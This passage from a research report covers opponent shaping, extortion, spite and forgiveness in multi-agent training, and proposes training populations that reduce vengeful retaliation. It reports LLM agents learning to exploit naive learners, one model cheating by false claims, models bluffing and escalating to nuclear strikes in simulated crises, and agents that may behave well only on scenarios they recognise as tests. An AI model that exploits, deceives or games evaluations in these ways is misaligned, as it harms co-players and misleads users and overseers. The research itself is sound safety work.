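An extorter profits from how its opponent adapts. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on another agent's learning, and *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) made it prominent with a method called LOLA. A LOLA learner improves its policy against the opponent as it will be after the opponent's next learning step, rather than as it is now, as an ordinary learner does, and accounts for how its own policy affects that step.

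Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its co-player cooperates and never after a defection, while the co-player cooperates in a share y of rounds. The agent earns y(2 − p) per round and the co-player earns y(2p − 1). An ordinary learner lowers p, because each cooperative move reduces its own earnings. Once p drops below 0.5, the co-player loses by cooperating and learns to stop.

Now suppose that the co-player's next update changes y by 0.2(2p − 1), and that p and y both start at 0.5. Raising p directly lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 per unit. It also increases the co-player's next update by 0.4 per unit, and each unit of y adds 1.5 to the agent's payoff, for a gain of 0.6. LOLA includes both effects, so it raises p. If the co-player were already cooperating in every round, the direct loss would be 1 per unit, which exceeds the gain, so LOLA would lower p and the agent would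 get a larger share. The same rule can therefore produce reciprocity or extortion, depending on how the co-player is behaving.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents trained together learned tit-for-tat, at least when their policies were small tables of probabilities. But each LOLA agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner whose learning it can influence. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to agents that press forward because they expect their opponents to comply. Two agents that each expect the other to yield could plausibly escalate, although neither paper tested for this.

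Shaping also matters to how spite arises, because it can reward an agent for an aggressive act even when the rival backs down only after later updates. This could teach agents useful deterrence that ordinary training misses, but it could also teach them to build a reputation for vengeance. Nobody seems to have measured which it teaches.

An agent can also shape a learner without predicting its updates. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated two players who adjusted their strategies between games, with the same payoffs as above. When both cared only about their own earnings, about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation. When one player instead followed a fairness rule, most runs ended in cooperation, even though the other player was still selfish and even when both had started out always defecting. The player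 following the rule mostly tried to reduce the gap when earnings were unequal, and tried to raise the total when they were close. The rule's drawback is that an agent following it will sometimes close a gap by making the richer player poorer.

### Experiments with language models and other sequence models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained one copy of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to shape how another copy learned. The two played a series of five 20-round games. The ordinary learner updated its weights after each game. The shaper saw a running count of earlier outcomes and updated only after the whole series, so training rewarded it for changes it had caused in the learner.

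Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and each earned 1 per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and its victim 0.10, although the victim could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the victim cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and the victim 1.01. Giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of the game did not produce the same effect, so extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

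Shaping could also help both players. In a stag hunt, where hunting the stag is worthwhile only if both players do it, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners hunted the hare. When one player was a shaper, both consistently hunted the stag, and both players' average earnings rose from 1.30 to 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs to favour mutual cooperation, the learner's earnings rose from 1 to 2.86. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs instead, it ended up cooperating while the learner defected.

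These were small models choosing between two single-word moves, but the results fairly clearly imply that an agent able to look several updates ahead will learn to exploit naive learners if its training pool contains no other opponents.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used a more varied pool of opponents. Their agents were small recurrent neural networks, which process a game as a sequence of moves but are far simpler than language models. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated opponent. Each random opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as above, and the agents were not told whom they were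 facing.

Agents trained in this pool learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. Without the random opponents, the agents ended up defecting against each other. They did the same when the researchers told them at the start of each game whether they faced a learner or a random opponent, and gave them the random opponent's five numbers.

Weis and colleagues explain this by building up the result in stages. An agent trained only against random opponents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it without changing its weights. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. With a standard algorithm, A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Two extorters that then trained together pushed each other towards cooperation,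 though with A2C some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

The agents end up cooperating, but they get there by trying to coerce each other. Partway through training, they still opened games by attempting extortion, and they often defected against opponents that didn't respond like tit-for-tat. An agent with this history might well exploit a trusting stranger after deployment. It also has no reason to cooperate with most random opponents. Cooperating increases its reward only if doing so raises the opponent's chance of cooperating in return by more than 50 percentage points. Among random opponents that react only to the agent's last move, just one in eight is that responsive.

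The experiments by Piche and colleagues come closest to the systems this report is about, because they trained a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Their method, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping. The agent played half its games against its current self and the other half against an earlier version saved during training. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used Split No-Comm, where two players simultaneously claim items that they value differently, and Trust-and-Split, where the players first exchange messages about how much each values some coins.

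The table gives the average earnings per round of three kinds of co-player against the trained agents.

| Co-player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.5 | 30.0 |
| Cooperative whatever happens | 102.7 | 37.1 |
| Another trained agent | 109.8 | 41.6 |

In Split No-Comm, a greedy player earned 82.5 against another greedy player, only 4 more against a trained agent, and 141.7 against an unconditional cooperator. Exploiting a trained agent therefore gained little, and a co-player did better by cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, a new model that trained against frozen copies of these agents learned to cooperate, while one that trained against GPT-OSS-120B cheated it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

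The trained agents were not fully cooperative, though. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed completely.

Training against old copies of the agent helped in one of the three games, Split No-Comm, where removing them cut average earnings from 111 to 83, about the greedy level. Removing them made little difference in the other two. When the researchers kept the old copies but removed the shaping term, agents became greedy in all three games, so a variety of old copies isn't enough by itself. The random opponents in the experiment by Weis and colleagues had a larger effect, perhaps because past versions of one agent are too similar to each other.

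None of these experiments systematically measured excessive or lasting retaliation. Piche and colleagues print example games in which the agent returns to cooperation after its opponent does. In one, it answers a single greedy round with two of its own. They don't report how often agents return to cooperation, how long they take, or whether they retaliate in the tenth and last round, when retaliation can no longer influence anyone. Weis and colleagues report earnings and cooperation rates but no test with an opponent that defects and then cooperates again. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how much a shaper exploits its victim, but not how either player treats an opponent that returns to cooperation. Their ordinary learners see only the previous round, but they could still hold a permanent grudge by defecting after anything except mutual cooperation. Most of these games also don't let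 players give up some of their own reward to punish an opponent.

A longer memory could change how much an agent cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history language models could see in four social dilemmas. Among models that answered without reasoning first, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in one game was 99% with a history length of 1 and 25% with a length of 80, while Gemma-3-12B's stayed near 100%. The drop may not reflect resentment, since the paper describes the collapses without reasoning as unstable and dependent on the random seed, and contrasts them with systematic retaliation. The result still suggests that developers should test for grudges with histories as long as those the agent will have in use.

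### What co-players can see

Spite works as a commitment only if others can detect it and respond. A developer controls much of this in training by deciding whether agents have names, whether their records carry over from earlier games, and whether co-players can read their reasoning. The table lists the behavior that training is expected to reward at each of four levels of visibility. These predictions come from the theory of commitment, and no experiment has compared the four levels.

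| What co-players can respond to | Measured punishment | A reputation for vengeance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the agent does | Loses | Loses |
| Its behaviour in the current game | Pays while enough of the game remains | Loses once the offender reforms or the game is nearly over |
| Its record from earlier games | Pays | Can pay, because revenge in one game frightens later opponents |
| Its preferences, directly | Pays, often without any punishing | Can pay even more, because opponents yield before any fight |

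The second level looks best for teaching an agent to deter others without becoming vengeful. Co-players would adapt to the agent during a game. After the game, the developer would shuffle the co-players, remove their names and erase the record.

The results of Weis and colleagues offer some support for this, since their agents cooperated when they had to infer whom they were facing and defected when they were told. But the labels mainly revealed which opponents were random, not how a fellow learner would respond to threats. The experiment therefore shows that hiding identity can preserve a reason to learn about others, but not that hiding dispositions prevents vengeance.

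Anonymity also makes it harder for coercive agents to recognise each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortionate and other coercive strategies normally evolve into milder ones, but can be stable if they recognise each other, since they can then spare their own kind and exploit everyone else. Even without names, agents might still recognise each other by their opening moves.

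An exploiter that can't tell agents apart can still respond to how common retaliation is in the population. Suppose cheating adds 6 to the exploiter's payoff and retaliation subtracts 8. The exploiter will stop cheating once more than three-quarters of the agents retaliate. Each agent then benefits from the others' retaliation whether or not it retaliates itself, so a tournament would gradually remove the punishers until cheating became worthwhile again. This would eliminate both vengeful agents and useful deterrence. Letting co-players respond within a game prevents this, because the agent that punishes gets some of the benefit.

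How long opponents have to adapt also matters. In another simulation, McAvoy and colleagues let the players' learning rules evolve. Selfish learning won when the rules changed about as fast as the players' strategies, but it often lost to the fairness rule when the rules changed slowly enough for opponents to adapt to them. By analogy, a developer who replaces co-players before they can adapt removes the reward for both credible threats and credible fairness.

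Anonymous training also leaves a gap, because deployed agents may well have names and public records. An agent that never had a reputation in training might not protect the one it gets, or might discover after deployment that frightening people works. Letting agents choose their partners during training could fill some of this gap. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents see one another's recent actions and choose whom to play with. An agent that can walk away from a cheat can deny it future profit without attacking it. Records would still matter, but mostly because they would give others a reason to trade with the agent.

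### A candidate training population

The following population is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole, and the shares are only a starting point. Its games would last around 100 rounds and include a costly move that harms the co-player, because otherwise training couldn't separate revenge from self-protection. Names and records would be erased between games, and each agent's reward would be its own earnings.

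| Co-player | Share of games | Selects for | Selects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and earlier copies of the agent | 30% | Cooperating with similar agents | Strategies that work only against the latest version |
| Random opponents, half of which reward cooperation | 20% | Working out whom it is facing | Fixed habits |
| Penitents with a limit | 15% | Resuming cooperation after amends | Grudges |
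| Extorters that adapt during the game | 15% | Refusing unfair splits | Giving in |
| Opponents that accept a fair penalty but answer a harsher one with greater harm | 10% | Proportion | Escalation |
| Defectors that never respond | 10% | Protecting itself cheaply | Costly punishment that has no effect |

The penitents' patience should be random and hidden from the agent. If every penitent gave up after exactly three rounds of retaliation, the agent would learn to retaliate for two. Defecting for an extra round earns the agent 1 more than cooperating would, but if ten rounds remain, losing the penitent's cooperation lowers the agent's total payoff by about 10. The extra round therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff if the chance that it makes the penitent give up is even a little over one in ten.

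The extorters should start with a high demand and lower it when doing so earns them more. They need to lower it well before the end of the game, or the agent will learn to submit.

The training pool leaves out unconditional cooperators because, as long as the reward is the agent's own earnings, the agent can only learn to exploit them. They belong in the test set, where they would show whether the agent takes advantage of trusting partners.

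The rest of the test set should contain opponents from families that the agent never met in training. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and these strategies won standard tournaments against the same collection. This shows the value of a large pool, but not how the strategies would do against opponents outside it. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and warned that results from a few arbitrarily chosen opponents may not generalise. A developer should also freeze the finished agent and train a new exploiter against it, as Piche and colleagues did.

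To find out what each member contributes, the developer could retrain the agent with one member missing at a time and repeat the last-deal tests. Removing the penitents should produce more grudges, for example, and removing the extorters should make the agent easier to intimidate. Each run of Piche and colleagues' most demanding game took about 48 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, eight runs each with the full population and its six reduced versions would take about 2,700 processor-hours.

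## The mix and order of training games

A general-purpose agent will train on many kinds of task, and only some of them will reward spite. Simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that a small share of harmful games can almost entirely determine an agent's attitude to others. A developer who keeps a few fiercely competitive tasks therefore might not be able to rely on the milder majority to outweigh them, as they could if the agent's attitude were a simple average over its tasks.

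### How much a rare game can matter

The simulated agents divide their time between two versions of the externality game, in which each agent's activity hurts the other if k is negative and helps it if k is positive. Some agents are rational and use a single α, the weight they put on the other agent's payoff, in both games. The rest play fixed numbers. Complexity lowers every agent's payoff slightly. A fixed-action agent loses 0.002 for each different number it uses. A rational agent loses 0.002 for its α and another 0.00001 for working out its best replies.

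Each simulation starts with 10 agents playing random strategies and runs for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switches to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population. It picks a random strategy instead with a probability that starts at 1% and drops to zero after about 20 rounds.

When the harmful game had an externality of −0.75 and the helpful game had one of 0.05, the agents evolved spite even if they spent only a small share of their time on the harmful game. Raising that share above about 0.1 barely changed how spiteful they became. With externalities of −0.05 and 0.75, a small share of time on the helpful game was enough to produce altruism. When the externalities were −0.5 and 0.5 and the agents split their time equally between the games, they became altruistic.

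The game's equations explain these results. An agent's α changes what it does only to the extent that its actions affect the other player. If k is 0.05, a spiteful agent plays almost exactly like an egoist, so its spite hardly changes what it earns. The pressure that a game puts on α grows roughly with the square of k, so a game with a k of −0.75 puts roughly 225 times as much pressure on α as one with a k of 0.05. For agents that differ only in α, the equations give a stable α of −0.17 when the harmful game takes up 1% of their time, −0.25 at 5%, −0.26 at 10% and −0.27 at 100%.

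The tilt towards altruism at −0.5 and 0.5 comes from the games' different stakes. Two egoists earn 0.44 each in the helpful game but only 0.16 in the harmful one, so a preference that suits the helpful game earns more. By the same equations, the two pressures balance when the harmful game takes up about 74% of the time. The simulations were close to this, with an α of 0.0004 when the harmful game took up 70% of the time.

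If training works in a similar way, the number of episodes doesn't reliably show how much a competitive task influences agents. Cutting such tasks from 40% of training to 10% might hardly reduce spite, while a modest number of tasks where agents can greatly help each other might offset them. For a population of egoists, one game with a k of 0.75 exerts as much pressure as almost five with a k of −0.75. A developer should record how strongly agents affect each other's rewards in each task, and how large those rewards are. With GRPO, the size of rewards would probably matter less, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation removes much of the difference between tasks.

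The model is very small, though, and to make preferences evolve, DiGiovanni and colleagues set the complexity charge per number at roughly the lowest level that made rational agents take over almost every time. The simulations therefore show what kind of preferences evolve if any do, but not how likely preferences are to evolve. With externalities of −0.5 and 0.5 and no charge, most populations played the egoists' equilibrium in each game. With a charge of 0.0015, rational agents took over at every mix tested. Total payoffs were then highest when the harmful game's share was 70% or less, and close to the lowest when it was 90%.

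A penalty of 0.002 is also 200 times the penalty for reasoning. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that the gap may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent has to acquire the ability to reason only once, while it needs a new rule of thumb in every new context.

The single α is a more serious mismatch with language models, because it prevents a simulated agent from being spiteful in one game and kind in the other. A language model can tell which task it is doing and might be aggressive only where aggression is rewarded. Its spite would then stay hidden until someone deployed the model on a similar task. The simulated agents also knew one another's preferences and played only two games of the same type. The result is a good reason to examine rare competitive tasks closely, but developers should not rely on 10% as a threshold.

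### Punishment that never happens

Changing the mix of games won't correct a punishment that agents never carry out. Macé and colleagues give the example of grim trigger, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Without errors, two copies of grim trigger always cooperate, so they never retaliate and they earn exactly as much as two copies of the milder tit-for-tat.

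Tit-for-tat benefits from the same kind of tie. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a tit-for-tat that never made errors would block evolution towards more generous strategies, because a generous newcomer would earn only what the residents already earn.

Errors break these ties. Suppose each player has a 1% chance per round of making the opposite of its intended move. The chance of at least one error in a round is then 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. The chance of at least one error is 87% in a 100-round game but only 18% in a 10-round game.

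The table shows what two players with the same strategy would earn. It uses the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, which differ from those in the previous section. A player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

| Strategy of both players | Per round, no errors | First 100 rounds, 1% errors | Long run, 1% errors |
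|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1.90 | 1.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.62 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections | 3 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

Two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation after an error. Two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until another error either restores cooperation or makes them both defect. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that, in the long run, two tit-for-tat players earn no more than two players who choose at random. Generous players return to cooperation within a few rounds. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves more generally that pairs of strategies in a broad generous class always return to mutual cooperation.

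### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with probability q. It should forgive as often as it can without making defection profitable. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, credit Molander, and later Nowak and Sigmund, with the formula

q = the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P),

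where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

Each fraction rules out one way of exploiting the agent. A co-player that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2. If it then cooperates again, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the co-player's payoff by 3. A single defection is therefore unprofitable if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A co-player that always defects earns 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation if q is at most 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so the agent can forgive at most a third of defections.

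The right forgiveness rate depends on how tempting it is to cheat. With the previous section's payoffs, both limits are 1/2, so that section's agent, which forgave a quarter of defections, could have been more lenient. In a 1992 simulation with Axelrod's payoffs and unavoidable errors, Nowak and Sigmund started with 100 strategies, and the one closest to forgiving a third of defections eventually eliminated the rest. Other strategies do better in some settings. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* reports that win-stay-lose-shift outperforms this one, though win-stay-lose-shift is vulnerable to constant defectors.

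Forgiveness can also go too far. When Grim arranged the agents on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful one, the best strategy appeared to be to forgive two-thirds of defections. A constant defector would earn 3.67 per round against such an agent, more than it could earn by cooperating. Agents this generous can survive only among others like themselves. An agent that trains mostly against copies of itself might become just as generous, and strangers could then exploit it.

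Errors favour forgiving strategies only when enough co-players respond to forgiveness by cooperating. In a population of generous players, a grim-trigger player eventually earns about 2.4 per round while the others earn 2.97, so errors put it at a disadvantage. But in a population of grim-trigger players, a generous player eventually earns about 0.7 while the others earn 1.03, because it keeps offering cooperation to players that will never accept.

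In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) found both outcomes in simulations where two players took turns. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other's by b. The researchers included all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states, set the error rate at 5% and started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies. One strategy, Forgiver, answers a defection with a single defection and then tries cooperating again whatever the other player does. The table shows how often the population settled into each of the three main outcomes.

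| Benefit of cooperation | Mixture led by Forgiver | Grim trigger | Constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

When b was 3, two Forgivers earned 174.8 each over 100 rounds, while two grim-trigger players earned 28.1 each. But a lone Forgiver in a grim-trigger population would have earned −12.7, so the population kept playing grim trigger even when Zagorsky and colleagues added random mutations. A developer who wants agents to learn forgiveness from errors should therefore make cooperation valuable and include some co-players that reliably return to cooperating.

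### Adding errors and amends

In an ordinary task environment, the developer could inject errors by corrupting a delivered file, delaying a payment or dropping a message. Very rare errors would put little pressure on an agent to change, since *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* finds that almost all the cooperative strategies it describes remain approximate equilibria when errors are vanishingly rare. But frequent errors make forgiveness harder to sustain. By Zagorsky and colleagues' formula for long games, Forgiver can keep out constant defectors only if the benefit of cooperation is at least 2.05 times its cost when the error rate is 1%, 2.28 times when it is 5% and 2.61 times when it is 10%.

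Injecting errors into the games directly reduces reward only slightly. Two generous tit-for-tat players average 2.97 per round with 1% errors and 2.86 with 5%, compared with 3 without errors. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* found that limited retaliation can help players keep their payoffs high when they make mistakes 2% of the time. It is harder to predict how injected errors would affect a language model's other abilities. They make rewards noisier, which slows learning, but practice with corrupted files and lost messages could make an agent more careful.

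An agent that causes an accident should have a way to repair it. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) analyses a strategy that does, contrite tit-for-tat. It tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player isn't.

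Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the offender cooperates and the victim defects, which doesn't affect the victim's standing because the defection was provoked. Both are now in good standing and go back to cooperating, so the accident leads to exactly one act of retaliation.

Faking an accident is unprofitable under this rule. The faker earns 5 from the defection and 0 while accepting its punishment, compared with 6 for cooperating in both rounds. If an apology were enough to regain good standing, faking would be profitable. An environment that lets agents make amends should therefore require them to give up more than they gained, for example through a refund with a surcharge.

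Contrition fails when a player misreads what the other did. If one player wrongly believes that the other is in bad standing, it punishes the other, who sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then keep punishing each other, much as tit-for-tat players do. Generosity still works here because it doesn't require the players to agree about who was at fault. Training should therefore include corrupted observations as well as corrupted actions. An agent trained only with accidental defections might learn to forgive them but still retaliate for defections that never happened.

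### Replacing and removing games

Macé and colleagues propose replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities without rewarding spite. They would keep the games that safety methods depend on, such as Debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Whether the replacement weakens the model depends on which feature of zero-sum games builds its abilities. The transfer of reasoning skills that *SPIRAL* reported might come from facing an opponent that keeps improving rather than from being rewarded for beating it.

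A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same negotiation exercises. The developer would reward one copy for how much more it gets than its partner, and the other for the value of its own share in deals where good bargaining also enlarges the total. If both copies reasoned equally well afterwards, the zero-sum reward would have had no extra benefit for reasoning, and it might have given the first copy a preference for the other side losing.

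Even if developers replace the games, the model may keep zero-sum habits from its other training data. Macé and colleagues cite research showing that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, and a model that imitates them could do the same. They also suggest filtering the data that models imitate, and telling the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in multi-agent settings.

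They also propose removing environments that reward aggression, as Chicken and the commodity market do. This seems to sacrifice more capability, because many disputes over a shared server or a limited budget work the same way. An agent trained without such conflicts would still face them after deployment. It might then give in to anyone who seemed determined, or fall back on whatever the human-written text in its training suggested.

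It seems better to keep these environments and add some in which agents can greatly help each other. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, a modest number of strongly helpful games can offset many harmful ones. The developer shouldn't add so many that the agent becomes altruistic towards everyone, because egoists can exploit such an agent.

### Searching for situations that provoke conflict

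Injected errors show how an agent reacts to betrayal only when an error happens to occur. A more direct method, proposed by Macé and colleagues, is to search adversarially for the situations that provoke the agent's worst behaviour and penalise spiteful responses.

The simplest version starts an episode partway through, just after a defection. With a 1% error rate, only about a third of 20-round games would contain an error, but every game that starts this way tests how the agent reacts to a defection. A more ambitious version would train a second model to write scenarios, rewarding it when the agent caused harm that brought the agent no future benefit. The developer would add the scenarios that provoked such harm to the agent's training set. As the agent improved, the second model would have to find less obvious provocations.

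The method depends on a judge that can distinguish spite from useful punishment. If the judge penalised all retaliation, the agent would learn never to retaliate, and anyone could exploit it. Each scenario should therefore have a near-identical version in which punishment would protect future business, and the developer should reward the agent for punishing moderately in that version. Even then, the agent might learn to recognise the style of the second model's scenarios and behave well only in those. Testing the agent on scenarios from a source never used in training would help to detect this.

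Running a second model and a judge adds a lot of computation, while starting from a recorded betrayal adds almost none. Macé and colleagues say that developers need to demonstrate that measures against spite don't significantly harm competitiveness. For any of these changes, that would mean measuring how much the agent earns against exploiters and how well it scores on ordinary tasks, both before and after the change.

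### Whether order matters

Evolutionary simulations give some reason to think that an agent should learn to resist exploitation before it learns to forgive. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, most populations ended in constant defection unless they included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. In populations that had one, defectors wiped out most of the trusting strategies, the near-tit-for-tat strategy then displaced the defectors, and forgiveness spread only after that. Grim repeated the simulation with 121 strategies. Near-tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated the defectors by generation 250, and strategies that forgave 10%, then 20%, then 30% of defections took over.

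The most forgiving of these won only after its share fell to less than a trillionth of its starting level. Grim calculated that it would have needed a population in the hundreds of trillions to survive that drop, and training runs involve far fewer agents. If a model stops forgiving during an early stage against exploiters, later stages may have no forgiveness left to reinforce, just as Tran and Yu's models never learned to wage price wars because they almost never tried one.

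This suggests starting with exploiters while preserving some forgiving behaviour, perhaps by including a few co-players that make amends, then gradually adding errors. Contrite tit-for-tat might reduce the need for a separate first stage. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, it invades a population of defectors as easily as tit-for-tat does, while generous tit-for-tat needs another strategy to invade first.

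Staged training has also changed how neural networks behave. Weis and colleagues produced extorters in one stage, and these moved towards cooperation in the next. But the opponents also changed between stages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. Evolution among fixed strategies is also an imperfect guide to training a single network, because later training might overwrite an early disposition or leave it in place.

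To measure the effect of order, a developer could train three copies of a model on the same episodes in different sequences. The first would meet exploiters and then errors, the second would meet errors and then exploiters, and the third would get all the episodes shuffled. All three would then face the last-deal tests and a newly trained exploiter. If the shuffled copy did as well as the others, the developer could skip the stages and avoid the risk of losing forgiveness early on.

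## Whether deterrence can survive with less retaliation

Several of the training changes in the previous sections would make an agent retaliate less often or less harshly. A developer might fear that the agent would lose its protection along with its vengefulness. The argument for that fear has four premises:

1. A threat deters only if the other party believes it.
2. The other party's belief follows the agent's real disposition.
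3. An agent with that disposition carries out the threat when deterrence fails.
4. Deterrence sometimes fails.

If all four are true, any agent that protects itself with threats will sometimes do harm, and training that removes all the harm also removes the protection. This leaves open how much harm deterrence requires, and whether an agent could protect itself in some other way.

### Belief and bluffing

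A threat can work even if the other party isn't sure it will be carried out. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the probability of punishment needed to deter an offender is the offender's gain divided by the penalty. If cheating gains 6 and the penalty is 24, a one-in-four chance of punishment is enough.

Threats can also fail to deter even when the other side believes them. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. Those games gave the players strong reasons not to back down, so threats might work better in ordinary commerce.

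A successful bluffer would deter others because they believed it would retaliate, even if it had no disposition to. Payne's games, in which players could announce one action and take another, show why bluffing is hard to keep up. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and opponents rated its recent signals "not credible" in 21% of assessments, compared with 8 or 9% for the other two models. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a serious escalation, made a much milder move, and on the next turn chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions. A record of bluffing can therefore make deterrence more likely to fail, because opponents can't tell which threats are real.

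Training that rewards an agent for bluffing its opponents might also teach it to deceive its users and developers, who need it to tell the truth about its intentions.

An agent could instead commit to being honest about whether it will fight. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that privately knows whether a disputed object is worth a war. The defender can create a penalty for backing down, for instance by publicly staking its reputation. If the penalty is large enough, even a defender that would rather concede has to fight, which causes extra wars with challengers that nothing can deter. If the penalty is too small, defenders that would rather concede bluff, challengers test the threats, and some of those challengers end up at war with a defender that is willing to fight.

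Their alternative is for the defender to commit, before it knows its own resolve, to a rule for revealing it. For example, it might hold a small military exercise if it turns out to be resolved and do nothing otherwise. The defender remains free to fight or concede. In one of their numerical examples, a third of challengers attack even when they are sure the defender will fight. If half of all defenders are resolved, revealing resolve leads to war in a sixth of encounters, compared with a third when every defender is bound to fight.

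A defender that honestly reveals it lacks resolve is exposed, because every challenger then knows it will concede. Sawada and colleagues find that a defender does better by attaching a penalty to its own retreat than by committing to reveal its resolve, provided it can make the penalty large enough. When it can't, the commitment gives it a higher payoff and leads to fewer wars. They suggest using laws or automated systems to make the commitment binding. For an AI agent, outsiders would need some way to check that it kept the commitment.

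An agent can also be genuinely ready to punish without wanting revenge. Macé and colleagues mention "updateless" punishment policies, which an agent chooses for their overall effect before knowing whether deterrence will work. If deterrence fails, the agent still carries out its threats, but goes no further than the policy requires. They warn that training an AI to have such a policy may be difficult in practice.

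It is hard to dispute that deterrence sometimes fails, so the most promising way to reduce harm is to change what the agent does afterward.

### Fighting some of the time

In Selten's entry game, an entrant gets 1 by staying out, 2 if the incumbent shares the market and 0 if it fights. If the incumbent fights with probability x, the entrant expects

2(1 − x) + 0 × x = 2 − 2x

from entering, so it stays out when x is above 0.5. An incumbent that always fights is twice as aggressive as it needs to be.

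A price war leaves both firms with 0 instead of 2, for a joint loss of 4. If the incumbent fights with probability x = 0.51, the expected joint loss each time deterrence fails drops to 0.51 × 4 = 2.04. The incumbent also does better than if it always fights. When one entrant in ten enters whatever happens, the incumbent averages 4.60 per meeting instead of 4.50. Its threat also remains worthwhile until about 75% of entrants ignore it, compared with 60% if it always fights.

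About half of all failures still end in a price war, though. For a catastrophic conflict, such as an attack on infrastructure, halving the probability might not make the risk acceptable.

The incumbent also has no reason of its own to randomise. Once a rival has entered the market, an incumbent that cares only about money prefers to share it, while one spiteful enough to fight prefers to fight every time. The randomness therefore has to come from a rule the agent reliably follows, or from a separate program that draws a random number and acts on it. If the agent could ignore the draw without being noticed, its threat to fight would again be a bluff.

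Setting x to 0.51 works only if entrants know x. An entrant that had to learn x by observation would need several hundred entries to tell 0.51 from 0.45. Suppose instead that entrants' estimates are spread evenly up to 0.1 on either side of the true value, and that one entrant in ten still enters regardless.

| Probability of fighting | Share of entrants that enter | Price wars per 100 meetings | Incumbent's average payoff |
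|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 26 | 2.97 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6 | 4.58 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 4.50 |

When x is 0.51, almost half of the entrants that could have been deterred think it is below 0.5 and enter. This causes more price wars than always fighting does. Of the values in the table, 0.6 gives the incumbent the highest payoff, with fewer price wars than either 0.51 or 1. A developer should therefore leave a margin above the threshold. The margin could be smaller if the developer published the agent's rule and let others test it.

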